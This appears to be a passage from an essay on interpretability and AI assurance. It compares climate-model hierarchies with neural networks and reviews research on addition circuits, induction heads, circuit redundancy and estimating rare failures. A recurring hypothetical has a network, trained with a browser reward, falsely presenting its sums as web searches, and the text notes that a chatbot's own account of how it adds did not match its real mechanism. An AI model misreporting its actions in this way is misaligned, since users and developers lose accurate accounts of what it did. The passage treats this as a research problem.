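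*The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (Held, 2005) proposes to fill the gap with a hierarchy of models in which scientists add or remove one major source of complexity at a time. Water, for example, affects the atmosphere by releasing heat when vapour condenses and by changing how radiation passes through the air. Held describes a model that keeps the released heat and ignores the effect on radiation, so that scientists can study the heat alone. The model produced quite different patterns of tropical rain under three treatments of convection, the rising of warm, moist air.

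He compares climate science with biology. Biologists who want to understand people can start with bacteria and work up through fruit flies and mice, because shared evolution gives them good reason to expect that much of what they learn will carry over. They also made faster progress by concentrating on a few species, such as the bacterium *E. coli* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, than they would have if each had picked their own species to study. No such series of simpler climates exists in nature, so climate scientists have to build one and agree to use it.

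Held also has a practical argument for people who only want better forecasts. He accepts that scientists should test each part of a simulation separately where they can, such as by checking the code for clear-sky radiation against laboratory measurements. They have no equally good check for convection, so they improve that part largely by tinkering. Some simulations exaggerate a double band of tropical rain in the eastern Pacific, and a scientist who knows which aspect of the convection code matters most for this error can make fewer random changes. The same would be true of a developer trying to get rid of calculator hacking by adjusting one training reward after another.

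Comprehensive simulations also go out of date. Held expected the global-warming simulations of 2005 to be of only historical interest once computers could represent deep convection in detail across the globe. He thought scientists should build them anyway, because decisions about the climate could not wait. But he argued that elegant models, which are only as elaborate as needed to capture one source of complexity, can have lasting value. His own candidate for climate science's equivalent of *E. coli* was a two-layer model of the atmosphere from 1956.

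Forecasts about networks become outdated even faster. A forecast of GPT-5.4's failure rates loses most of its practical use when a successor replaces the model, while the account of modular addition as rotation around a circle is as good as it was in 2023. But an account can remain correct without being relevant to the network now in use.

### Rival plans for climate models

Katzav and Parker (2015), in *The future of climate modeling*, compare Held's plan with two others and estimate what each would add to existing practice:

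| Approach | What scientists would build | Gain in understanding | Gain in prediction | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | A few shared simulations with a resolution of about 1 km | Hard to tell | Possibly large, but hard to tell beyond seasonal forecasts | Very large |
| Hierarchy | A linked series from simple to detailed | Significant | Some | Small |
| Pluralist | Many models with different assumptions, some based mainly on data | Some | Some | Moderate |

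Supporters of the unified approach to climate modelling want more realism, much as supporters of simulation do in AI. The best coupled climate simulations in 2015 had a resolution of about 50 km. Katzav and Parker doubted that finer ones would help with decisions soon, because scientists would need computers unlikely to be available before the 2030s, and then years or decades of outcomes to check the forecasts against. This objection is much weaker for neural networks, because developers of AI systems can observe outcomes within weeks of a release.

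The pluralist approach resembles Levins's use of several models with different false assumptions, but models are often less independent than they look. Katzav and Parker cite an analysis of 24 climate models that behaved like only about eight independent ones. Networks trained on much the same web pages may also share faults. If so, agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent networks.

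Katzav and Parker expect the hierarchy of climate models to bring the most understanding for the resources it requires, but they question how much it can provide. An explanation that works for a simple system can fail in a complex one. For example, biologists cannot fully explain a protein's shape by how a cell assembles it from RNA instructions, because other proteins help it fold. Likewise, new feedbacks in a more complex climate model may overturn what scientists learned from a simpler one, and only a test at each level can show whether they do.

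A more recent essay by a climate researcher, *Model Diversity and Model Hierarchies*, suggests that Held got only part of what he asked for. Researchers use hierarchies, but often each uses a different one. Cheap computing has made it easy to set up a new model for each question, which makes results hard to compare. Even in the study of mid-latitude weather, where a standard hierarchy exists, researchers have kept altering a well-known model that Held helped to devise, and each variant differs a little more from the original. Large projects now compare many models, but they look for results that all the models share and don't examine any one of them in depth. Held's plan has therefore not been fully tried, and it has failed so far because researchers have not coordinated their work.

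### What a hierarchy for networks would contain

For a network, the hierarchy could begin with a case simple enough to solve by hand and end with the deployed product. The following hypothetical hierarchy for calculator hacking assumes that a reward for using the browser caused the behaviour, which nobody has established.

1. A toy system chooses between a calculator that is right 99% of the time and a browser that is right 95% of the time. It earns 1 for a right answer and an extra b for opening the browser. The browser earns more on average when 0.95 + b > 0.99, so the system should switch when b exceeds 0.04.
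2. A small transformer learns to answer arithmetic questions with the same two tools and the same rewards. The developer varies b and checks whether the switch still comes near 0.04.
3. A small language model gets the same training but also has to tell the user what it did. The developer can now see whether it presents sums as searches.
4. A larger language model gets the same training mixed with many other tasks.
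5. The deployed network runs with its real tools and instructions.

If the false reports first appeared at the third step and disappeared when b was zero, the developer would have good evidence about their cause in that small language model. If they appeared only at the fourth step, the cause would have to involve size or the other tasks, and the developer could use one more network to separate the two. Researchers could add other intermediate steps, such as networks trained to keep most of their weights at zero.

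Networks are more like Held's fruit flies than his climate models in one respect, which is that each step in the hierarchy is a real system that researchers can experiment on. If they need a system halfway between two others, they can train it, whereas climate scientists can't make a planet with half the Earth's water. But nobody can train systems at will near the top of the hierarchy, where a single training run is very expensive and outsiders seldom have access to the weights.

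Researchers who study neural networks also lack the assurance biologists get from evolution, that species with a common ancestor are likely to share mechanisms. Two networks may have the same architecture and training method but use different mechanisms. A chat network is trained from a base network, which is a reason to expect similar circuits in both, but a small network trained from scratch has no such relation to a large one.

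Even a small change in training conditions can alter how a network arranges its features internally. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, making the features slightly rarer changed their arrangement from opposite pairs to a pentagon, so a researcher who had studied only the pairs would have described the next network wrongly. The most successful example so far of applying results from small networks to larger ones is the transfer of learning rates from narrow networks to wide ones, which changes only the width.

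Getting researchers to study the same simple models is likely to be harder than in climate science, because a student can train a new small network in an afternoon. Modular addition comes closest to being a shared model organism, like the fruit fly in biology, since several teams have analysed networks trained on it and built on one another's findings. It is an odd choice for studying safety, however, because a network that only adds numbers doesn't interact with users and so can't mislead them.

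### Choosing between explanations

Concentrating on one system also reveals disagreements. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied the same mathematical task, a generalisation of modular addition. Both produced apparently valid explanations of the same network, but the mechanisms they described were inconsistent with each other.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for criteria to decide such cases. An explanation must at least describe causes inside the network and make predictions that could turn out false. Among explanations that do so, they give most weight to three qualities: simplicity, success on data that nobody had when the explanation was written, and being hard to vary. The last idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would improve the score

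log P(data | E) − k(E),

where the first term measures how probable the explanation makes the observations and k(E) is its complexity.

Suppose the pharmacy's developer says that the network omits a warning exactly when the customer uses a brand name. The explanation gives each of its predictions a probability of 0.9, and it is correct on 97 of 100 test questions. Listing the three exceptions would raise the probability it gives to the network's actual behavior on each from 0.1 to 0.9, a total gain of 3 × log₂ 9, or about 9.5 bits. But specifying which three of the 100 questions are exceptions takes log₂ 161,700, or about 17.3 bits, so the list lowers the score by nearly 8 bits. A single condition that covered all three and took six bits to state would raise the score. The result depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers still lack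 an agreed measure.

By their criteria, circuit explanations do well on accuracy and on making testable predictions. They do poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. A hierarchy would help, since researchers could write an explanation for one network and test it unchanged on the next.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly. This method uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy at a given task. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for most tasks. A faithful explanation allows a much shorter proof whose bound is still close to the true accuracy, so researchers can judge an explanation by the length of the proof and the closeness of the bound. They don't yet know how to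 get useful bounds this way for much larger networks.

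## Whether simple mechanisms hold in large networks

Addition is the best case for following a mechanism from a toy network to a large one. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer added numbers by rotating around a circle. Other researchers have since examined addition in small networks with slightly different designs, language models with billions of weights, and a commercial chatbot. They found repeating, circle-like patterns at every size but disagree about how the networks use them.

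### Two algorithms on one circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the rotation method, which they call the Clock algorithm. They then fixed the attention in a second network so that it always weighted both numbers equally. That network also learned to answer every sum correctly, but by a different method, which they named the Pizza algorithm.

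Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The Clock adds the two angles. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out the answer from its direction. In the earlier example of 3 + 4 modulo 5, the numbers are at 216° and 288°, so the midpoint lies at 252°. Doubling that gives 504°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 144°, the position of 2.

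The midpoint is a poor guide when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because it then falls close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The same weakness appears in the formulas. If A, B and C are the angles of the two numbers and a possible answer, that answer's score is

Clock: cos(A + B − C)

Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is about 0.03 for two numbers 29 steps apart on a circle of 59, so the right answer scores barely higher than the wrong ones. On a circle with twice the frequency, the same two numbers are neighbours and the factor is almost 1. Several circles together can therefore handle pairs that one circle handles badly. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

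The extra factor also gave the researchers a way to tell the algorithms apart. They isolated single circles in the Pizza network and compared its output scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who knew only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% and attributed the rest to noise.

The researchers varied how much of the normal attention a network kept to see what determines whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza. Networks with more attention used the Clock and those with less used the Pizza, with a sharp switch between them. Wider networks needed more attention to use the Clock. The Clock probably requires more attention because it has to multiply numbers, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU layers produce easily.

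Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Many of these networks had deliberately weakened attention, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary transformers. Even so, a few extra layers made the simple mechanism less common on the same task, which suggests it is less likely to carry over to a network with dozens of layers.

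Two networks can give the same answer to every possible question and still work differently, which matters for assurance. If later training or added noise disturbed the circles, the Pizza network would probably fail first on pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other, while nothing in the Clock network's method would make it fail there first.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary, non-modular addition from general text, without special training. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Their main tool was activation patching. They ran a network on one sum and saved its activations, then ran it on a different sum and replaced a single component's activation with the saved one. If this changed the answer's probability,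 the component played a part in the calculation.

In the smaller Llama network, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for nearly all of its arithmetic. Most of them respond to simple patterns. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others are active when, say, the first number is even. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules like these.

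Each rule has only a small effect, but the effects add up. For 226 − 68, the neuron just described favours every number from 150 to 180. If a second neuron favoured numbers ending in 8 and a third favoured those from 140 to 165, 158 would be the only number favoured by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics because the rules have no fixed order and none of them computes the answer alone.

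They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that follow one rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. They also switched off, for each sum separately, neurons that follow the rules the sum satisfied. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons that follow other rules.

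Saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training showed the bag of heuristics growing gradually. It was already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage when the network could do arithmetic well. There was no sign of one method replacing another, whereas Nanda and colleagues' small network memorised answers first and then switched to rotation.

### Numbers on a helix

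A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same networks. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these networks, a number's activations lie close to a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. Position along the line roughly tracks the number's size, and positions around the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

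To add 36 and 59, a network could add their angles on each circle and drop any full turns, as on a clock. On the circle of ten, 36 is at the position of 6, which is 216°, and 59 is at the position of 9, which is 324°. These sum to 540°, or 180° after dropping a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle of a hundred, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, which sum to 342°, the position of 95. The numbers 95 and 195 share a position on that circle but not on the line.

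Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that the networks use the helix rather than merely contain it. They gave GPT-J a sum, replaced its activations for the first number with those of a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 8.34 with the real activations, 7.21 with a nine-term helix, and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

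They also traced the steps through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the calculation that produces the new helix from the two old ones. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities of the Clock, which would make it the same algorithm.

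The evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer. Llama was the most accurate of the three networks, getting 98% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that a difference in the design of Llama's layers explains the weaker evidence. They also warn that networks of other sizes may have learned other algorithms.

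Some of the disagreement with Nikankin and colleagues is about the level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the 1% of GPT-J's neurons that matter most for addition and found activity that repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. A neuron that responds whenever the sum is even follows a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' account and uses the period-2 component of the helix in Kantamneni and Tegmark's. Values calculated from helix-based formulas gave about 75% of the performance of the neurons' actual values.

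Errors remain an open question. A rotation treats every pair of numbers the same way, so any failures should follow a regular pattern, while a collection of rules can have gaps anywhere. Nikankin and colleagues compared sums that the smaller Llama 3 network got right with sums it got wrong. The wrong ones satisfied more of the rules on average, but the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The number of rules that apply to a sum therefore doesn't show whether the network will get it right.

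### A commercial network's two paths

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time. Their method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces many of the network's neurons with features that are easier to interpret (30 million in this case) and diagrams how those features influence one another on a single prompt.

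For 36 + 59, the diagram showed two parallel paths. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a final 6 and a final 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the first path's estimate can be off by up to 4 without changing the answer.

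The features that add last digits were also active in text that wasn't about arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the network's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence for the explanation than a drop in accuracy would be, because the network gave the specific wrong answer that the explanation implies.

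The network's written explanation of how it adds was the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the diagram did not contain that method.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the method worked. They estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the network is doing. Their addition result shows that this mechanism exists in a commercial network, but not how many of the network's sums depend on it.

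The studies of language models all found components that track last digits or other repeating properties, as well as components that track rough size. None found the network carrying digits. Someone who had studied only modular addition would have been right to look for circles in language models. But the small network's frequencies depended on its random starting weights, whereas the language models' periods follow the decimal system. Modular addition also does not require tracking rough size, because its totals wrap around to zero.

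So the toy network was a good source of hypotheses but an incomplete description of the larger networks. The agreement also doesn't cover every language model. All the networks in the two studies of openly available language models treat a short number such as 59 as a single unit of text. Gemma 2, a language model from Google, splits numbers into single digits, so it must also have some way of combining them.

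### Induction heads in larger networks

Induction heads are a less encouraging example. These attention heads copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head favours "sat".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a network's ability to improve its predictions using earlier parts of the text. They studied 34 transformers and removed attention heads more than 50,000 times. Removing the induction heads from small networks greatly reduced in-context learning. For large networks, their evidence was mainly correlational. Induction heads formed at the same point in training at which in-context learning suddenly improved.

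They extended their claim from small networks to large ones with an argument from continuity. Many of their measurements changed smoothly as networks got larger, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same. They acknowledged that this argument was much weaker than their evidence from small networks, and called the overall case preliminary and indirect.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the idea in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose activations represent a task. Given "hot, cold; tall, short; fast", a network should continue with "slow", and the function vector would represent something like "give the opposite". To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so its examples no longer revealed the task.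 They then inserted a head's average activation from intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

The main test used 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Removing function vector heads cut accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger networks. But a head that scores highly as one type often scores fairly highly as the other, so some heads might have served both functions. The researchers therefore repeated the test, removing induction heads but keeping the strongest function vector heads. In networks with more than a billion weights, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. In the smallest network, the two types mattered about equally.

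The small-network result does not extend to learning from examples in larger networks. Larger networks also contain induction heads, which still copy repeated text, but learning from examples does not depend much on them.

This doesn't quite refute Olsson and colleagues, who measured in-context learning by comparing how well a network predicts the 500th word-piece of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads on that measure in networks with over 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed as networks grew. The two teams used "in-context learning" to refer to different behaviours, which have different mechanisms.

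The mechanisms may still be related. In the networks whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and the change never went the other way. They suggest that induction heads help the network learn the more complex function vector heads, but nobody has yet tested this by removing induction heads during training. If they are right, the small-network account explains where the larger network's mechanism came from but not how it works.

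A mistake of this kind could easily affect assurance. Suppose the pharmacy puts ten model answers in its network's instructions, and one of them leaves out a warning. A developer checking whether the network would leave out warnings too might monitor the induction heads and miss the heads that matter, if they had read only the research on small networks. Even 7 billion weights is small by current standards, so which heads matter most could change again in the networks people use.

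### Simplified versions of the same network

Similar trouble can arise within a single network. Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them. They may keep only the few directions in which the activations vary most, or cluster similar activations and treat each cluster as a single state. The simplified version is a minimal model of the network, and researchers usually check it on data like the training data.

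Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified versions of trained networks on both familiar and new kinds of data. They trained transformers on tasks that included completing code and handling strings of nested brackets, in which every closing bracket must match the right opening one. The simplified versions consistently followed the original network more closely on familiar data than on new data. Sometimes a simplified version failed on new data that the network handled correctly, and sometimes it did better than the network.

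If only one bracket string in a thousand is more than five levels deep, the activity that separates the sixth level from the seventh will hardly vary across the sample. A method that keeps the directions of greatest variation will probably discard it. The simplified model would still agree with the network on most strings, which would hide the failure, as with decision trees that copy a network.

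For assurance, the more serious error is a simplified version that works where the network fails, because the developer may trust an explanation that looks sound and release a faulty network. A simplified version that fails where the network works only causes a false alarm and wastes some of the developer's time. Both errors can occur even when the simplified version closely matches the network on familiar data.

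The obvious remedy is to test the simplified version on unfamiliar inputs too, as Friedman and colleagues did, but the developer then has to guess which inputs will matter. As a further precaution, Lindsey and colleagues measure the gap between the real activations and those of their replacement features for each prompt, and include it in the diagram as an error term that nobody can interpret. If the error term is large, the reader at least knows that the explanation is missing something on that prompt.

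### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network's behaviour can also have several explanations that match it perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) investigates this in networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that every candidate explanation can be listed. Several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network didn't resolve this, since several algorithms could fit.

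A function that is true when exactly one of a and b is true shows how little it takes. One circuit could check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Another could check for a without b, check for b without a, and accept either. The two circuits agree on all four possible inputs. If a network has room for both, one researcher could delete everything except the first and find that the network still works, while another does the same with the second. Each would have found a sufficient circuit and could publish it as the explanation. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of two teams with inconsistent explanations of one network suggests that this can happen in practice.)

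The danger for the pharmacy is an incomplete repair. Suppose the developer finds and disables a circuit that makes the network leave out warnings. If a second circuit does the same thing in slightly different circumstances, the omissions will continue, and the developer's explanation won't have accounted for them.

One reply is that researchers should use stronger tests. Deleting each circuit alone, then both together, would reveal the redundancy, because only the last deletion would stop the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single deletion can show that a component is causally relevant, but not what it does. When researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later parts of the network sometimes make up for some of the loss, so the measured effect partly reflects this compensation.

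They give a similar case from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but a permanent injury to the same region disrupts the song only temporarily. Each experiment alone would suggest a different role for the region.

Hu and colleagues advise stating what operation a component performs and then deriving predictions that a rival account wouldn't make. A good prediction specifies which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same. Lindsey and colleagues came close to this standard when they replaced the last-digit feature. Many accounts of that feature would have fit the result of simply deleting it, but few would have predicted that replacing it would produce 1998.

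The other reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the correct one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

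Their argument works well when two accounts describe different levels, but less well when they predict different things. The heuristics in GPT-J and the helix that their neurons seem to read may both be accurate, much as a biologist can describe either a muscle or its cells. But if one account predicts that the pharmacy's omissions will stop after a repair and another predicts that they won't, the developer can't accept both. Agreement on what is causally relevant may be enough for a developer to choose where to intervene, but predicting what the network will do afterwards requires an account that has passed a test its rivals would fail.

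### Which parts of an explanation should stay the same

Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of what to study, whether a neuron, a feature or a whole circuit, as a hypothesis that later evidence can overturn. To turn a local finding into a general claim about mechanisms, they say, researchers then have to establish that the network uses the information found in it, what each component does with that information, how the components depend on one another, and which of these findings hold in other networks.

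Research on addition has covered part of that list. Patching shows that the networks use the helix, and the broad order of the steps in GPT-J is fairly clear, but the exact calculation in the middle is still unknown. Across the three networks that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, the circles for single numbers look stable, but the role of the helix for the sum seems less stable.

The last item may have a more hopeful answer than the work on induction heads suggests. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 research in which the algorithms circuits carried out stayed fairly consistent across training and network size, although the components changed. They draw a similar lesson from sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same network may learn different individual features, but the two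 sets can span much the same region of activation space.

If these results are typical, a description of an algorithm should transfer between networks more often than a list of heads or neurons. But researchers' only evidence is the networks they have checked, and they have no argument like renormalisation to show which details don't matter. Zhong and colleagues' experiments also show that the algorithm itself can change.

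### Networks built to have simple circuits

A developer could also avoid some of these problems by training a network whose mechanisms are easier to find. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code and forced most of their weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the network that was unnecessary for the task.

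One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses two neurons to detect a quotation mark and identify its type, and an attention head to copy that type to the end of the text. The circuit still worked without the rest of the network, and the network failed when the circuit was removed. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

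Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability. At a fixed size, networks with sparser weights had simpler circuits but were less capable. Increasing the size improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a commercial language model has.

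In Held's terms, these networks are a step between the toy and the deployed product. Unlike Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, they learn from real code, but their circuits are still small enough to read in full. Linking them to ordinary networks still requires separate evidence. Gao and colleagues have started to look for it by training sparse networks with connections that translate activations between them and existing ordinary networks. Changing a feature in the sparse network can then produce a corresponding change in the ordinary network's behaviour, though they describe these results as preliminary.

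## Whether knowing the mechanism helps with rare failures

Rare failures allow a direct comparison between studying a network's mechanism and running it. Both methods can estimate the probability p that the network fails on a random input, so researchers can check which is more accurate for the same amount of computing.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the pharmacy runs its advice network on n randomly drawn customer questions and finds no fatal advice. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so the pharmacy can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. After a million runs without a failure, this upper bound is three in a million.

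A failure that occurs once in 10 million answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing in those million runs, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion answers. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a billion, the pharmacy would need three billion runs without a failure, which is 300 years of questions at ten million a year. OpenAI's simulations have the same limitation, and the company doesn't expect them to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

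Sampling works much better if testers know which inputs are likely to cause failures. Suppose the fatal advice concerns only methotrexate, a drug that many patients must take weekly, not daily, and one question in 10,000 mentions it. An overall failure rate of one in 10 million is then one in 1,000 among those questions. Testing 10,000 of them should produce about ten failures, and dividing the observed rate by 10,000 estimates the overall probability. Statisticians call this importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution that favours failures, then multiply each result by the ratio of the input's probability in real use to its probability in the test. The pharmacy can do this without knowing how the network works internally, but it will miss any failures that involve other drugs.

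### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the probabilities of rare failures from the structure of the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Finding it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results.

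Testing each condition separately is enough to estimate the rate of a rare failure only if the conditions are independent. Suppose the pharmacy's network recommends a fatal dose only when it misreads a unit, ignores the patient's weight and fails to show a warning, and each of these happens once in a thousand answers. If they are independent, all three coincide once in a billion answers. If misreading the unit also suppresses the warning, they coincide once in a million answers, a thousand times as often. Researchers have to check whether the conditions share a cause, by testing them in combination or by tracing how the network computes them.

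ARC's general conjecture is called the matching sampling principle. If M is a network with weights θ, sampling estimates its average output by running it on 1/ε² random inputs, where ε sets the desired accuracy. The expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that an algorithm G can do at least as well in about the same computing time without sampling, provided someone also gives it a suitable explanation π of the network's structure. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights. In symbols, G must satisfy

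E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

where x is the random input and c is a randomly chosen context, such as the topic of the customer's question. Without c, the explanation could consist of the answer and nothing else. With it, G has to estimate the average for whichever topic comes up.

G must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that the network treats untested inputs like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^20 possible inputs, about a million, and a crude analysis predicts an average output of zero. The network is then run on 100 of those inputs and outputs 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, until it had a reason to expect the same output elsewhere. The rule forces researchers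 to find that reason, though the estimate looks perverse.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. Suppose a circuit with 100 binary inputs outputs 1 on 49% of them, where a crude analysis predicts 50%. Random sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If only ten of the inputs affect the output, an estimator given an explanation that identifies those ten can check all 1,024 combinations of them and get the exact figure. This argument is an intuition, not a proof, and the conjecture has some bold consequences. One is that it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

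The principle is compatible with Wolfram's irreducibility, the idea that some calculations have no shortcut. For those calculations, the estimator can check individual cases, and ARC expects it only to match sampling. ARC hopes it will do much better on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure.

Unlike most other defenders of understanding, ARC does not require that a person understand anything. Its explanations could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, since only an algorithm has to use them. De Regt holds that understanding is something a person has, so on his view ARC could succeed completely without anyone understanding the network. Success would show that reading the weights can work better than running the network, but it would lend little support to the claim that people need simple models.

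It must also be possible to find the explanation. In the version of the principle that matters most in practice, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, and takes no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. ARC would consider doubling the training time a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC's main method so far, cumulant propagation, calculates how a whole distribution of inputs changes as it passes through a network. A single neuron shows the basic step. Suppose it computes

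z = 3x₁ + 4x₂

and then applies ReLU, and that x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then z also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0, a variance of 3² + 4² = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. ReLU turns the negative half into zeros. For any bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. Here the average is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The mean square is half of 25, so the variance is 12.5 − 3.98 = 8.52. To get the average to within about 0.01 by sampling, someone would have to run the neuron about 85,000 times.

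The next layer is harder because the neuron's output no longer follows a bell curve. Half of its values are zero and the rest stretch out to the right, so its skewness is about 1.64. But a neuron in the next layer adds many such outputs. If it adds 256 independent ones with equal weights, the skewness falls by a factor of 16, to about 0.10, as it does for coin tosses after eight rounds of pairing. The sum is close to a bell curve again, so the same formula approximates the next layer well. The approximation improves as the network gets wider, but each extra layer adds some error.

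Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second are the variances and covariances. The third and higher ones are all zero for a bell curve, so they describe how far a distribution departs from it. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order K and updates them at every layer. A higher K gives more accuracy but greatly increases the number of values to compute, since a full table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has nearly 17 million entries.

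### Random networks

ARC tested the method on networks with random weights, as every network has before training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used plain layered networks with ReLU and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. They computed reference values from about 17 billion samples per network.

With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets ranging over seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The researchers also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers networks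 with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, though they believe it extends further. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not tried hard to optimise the code.

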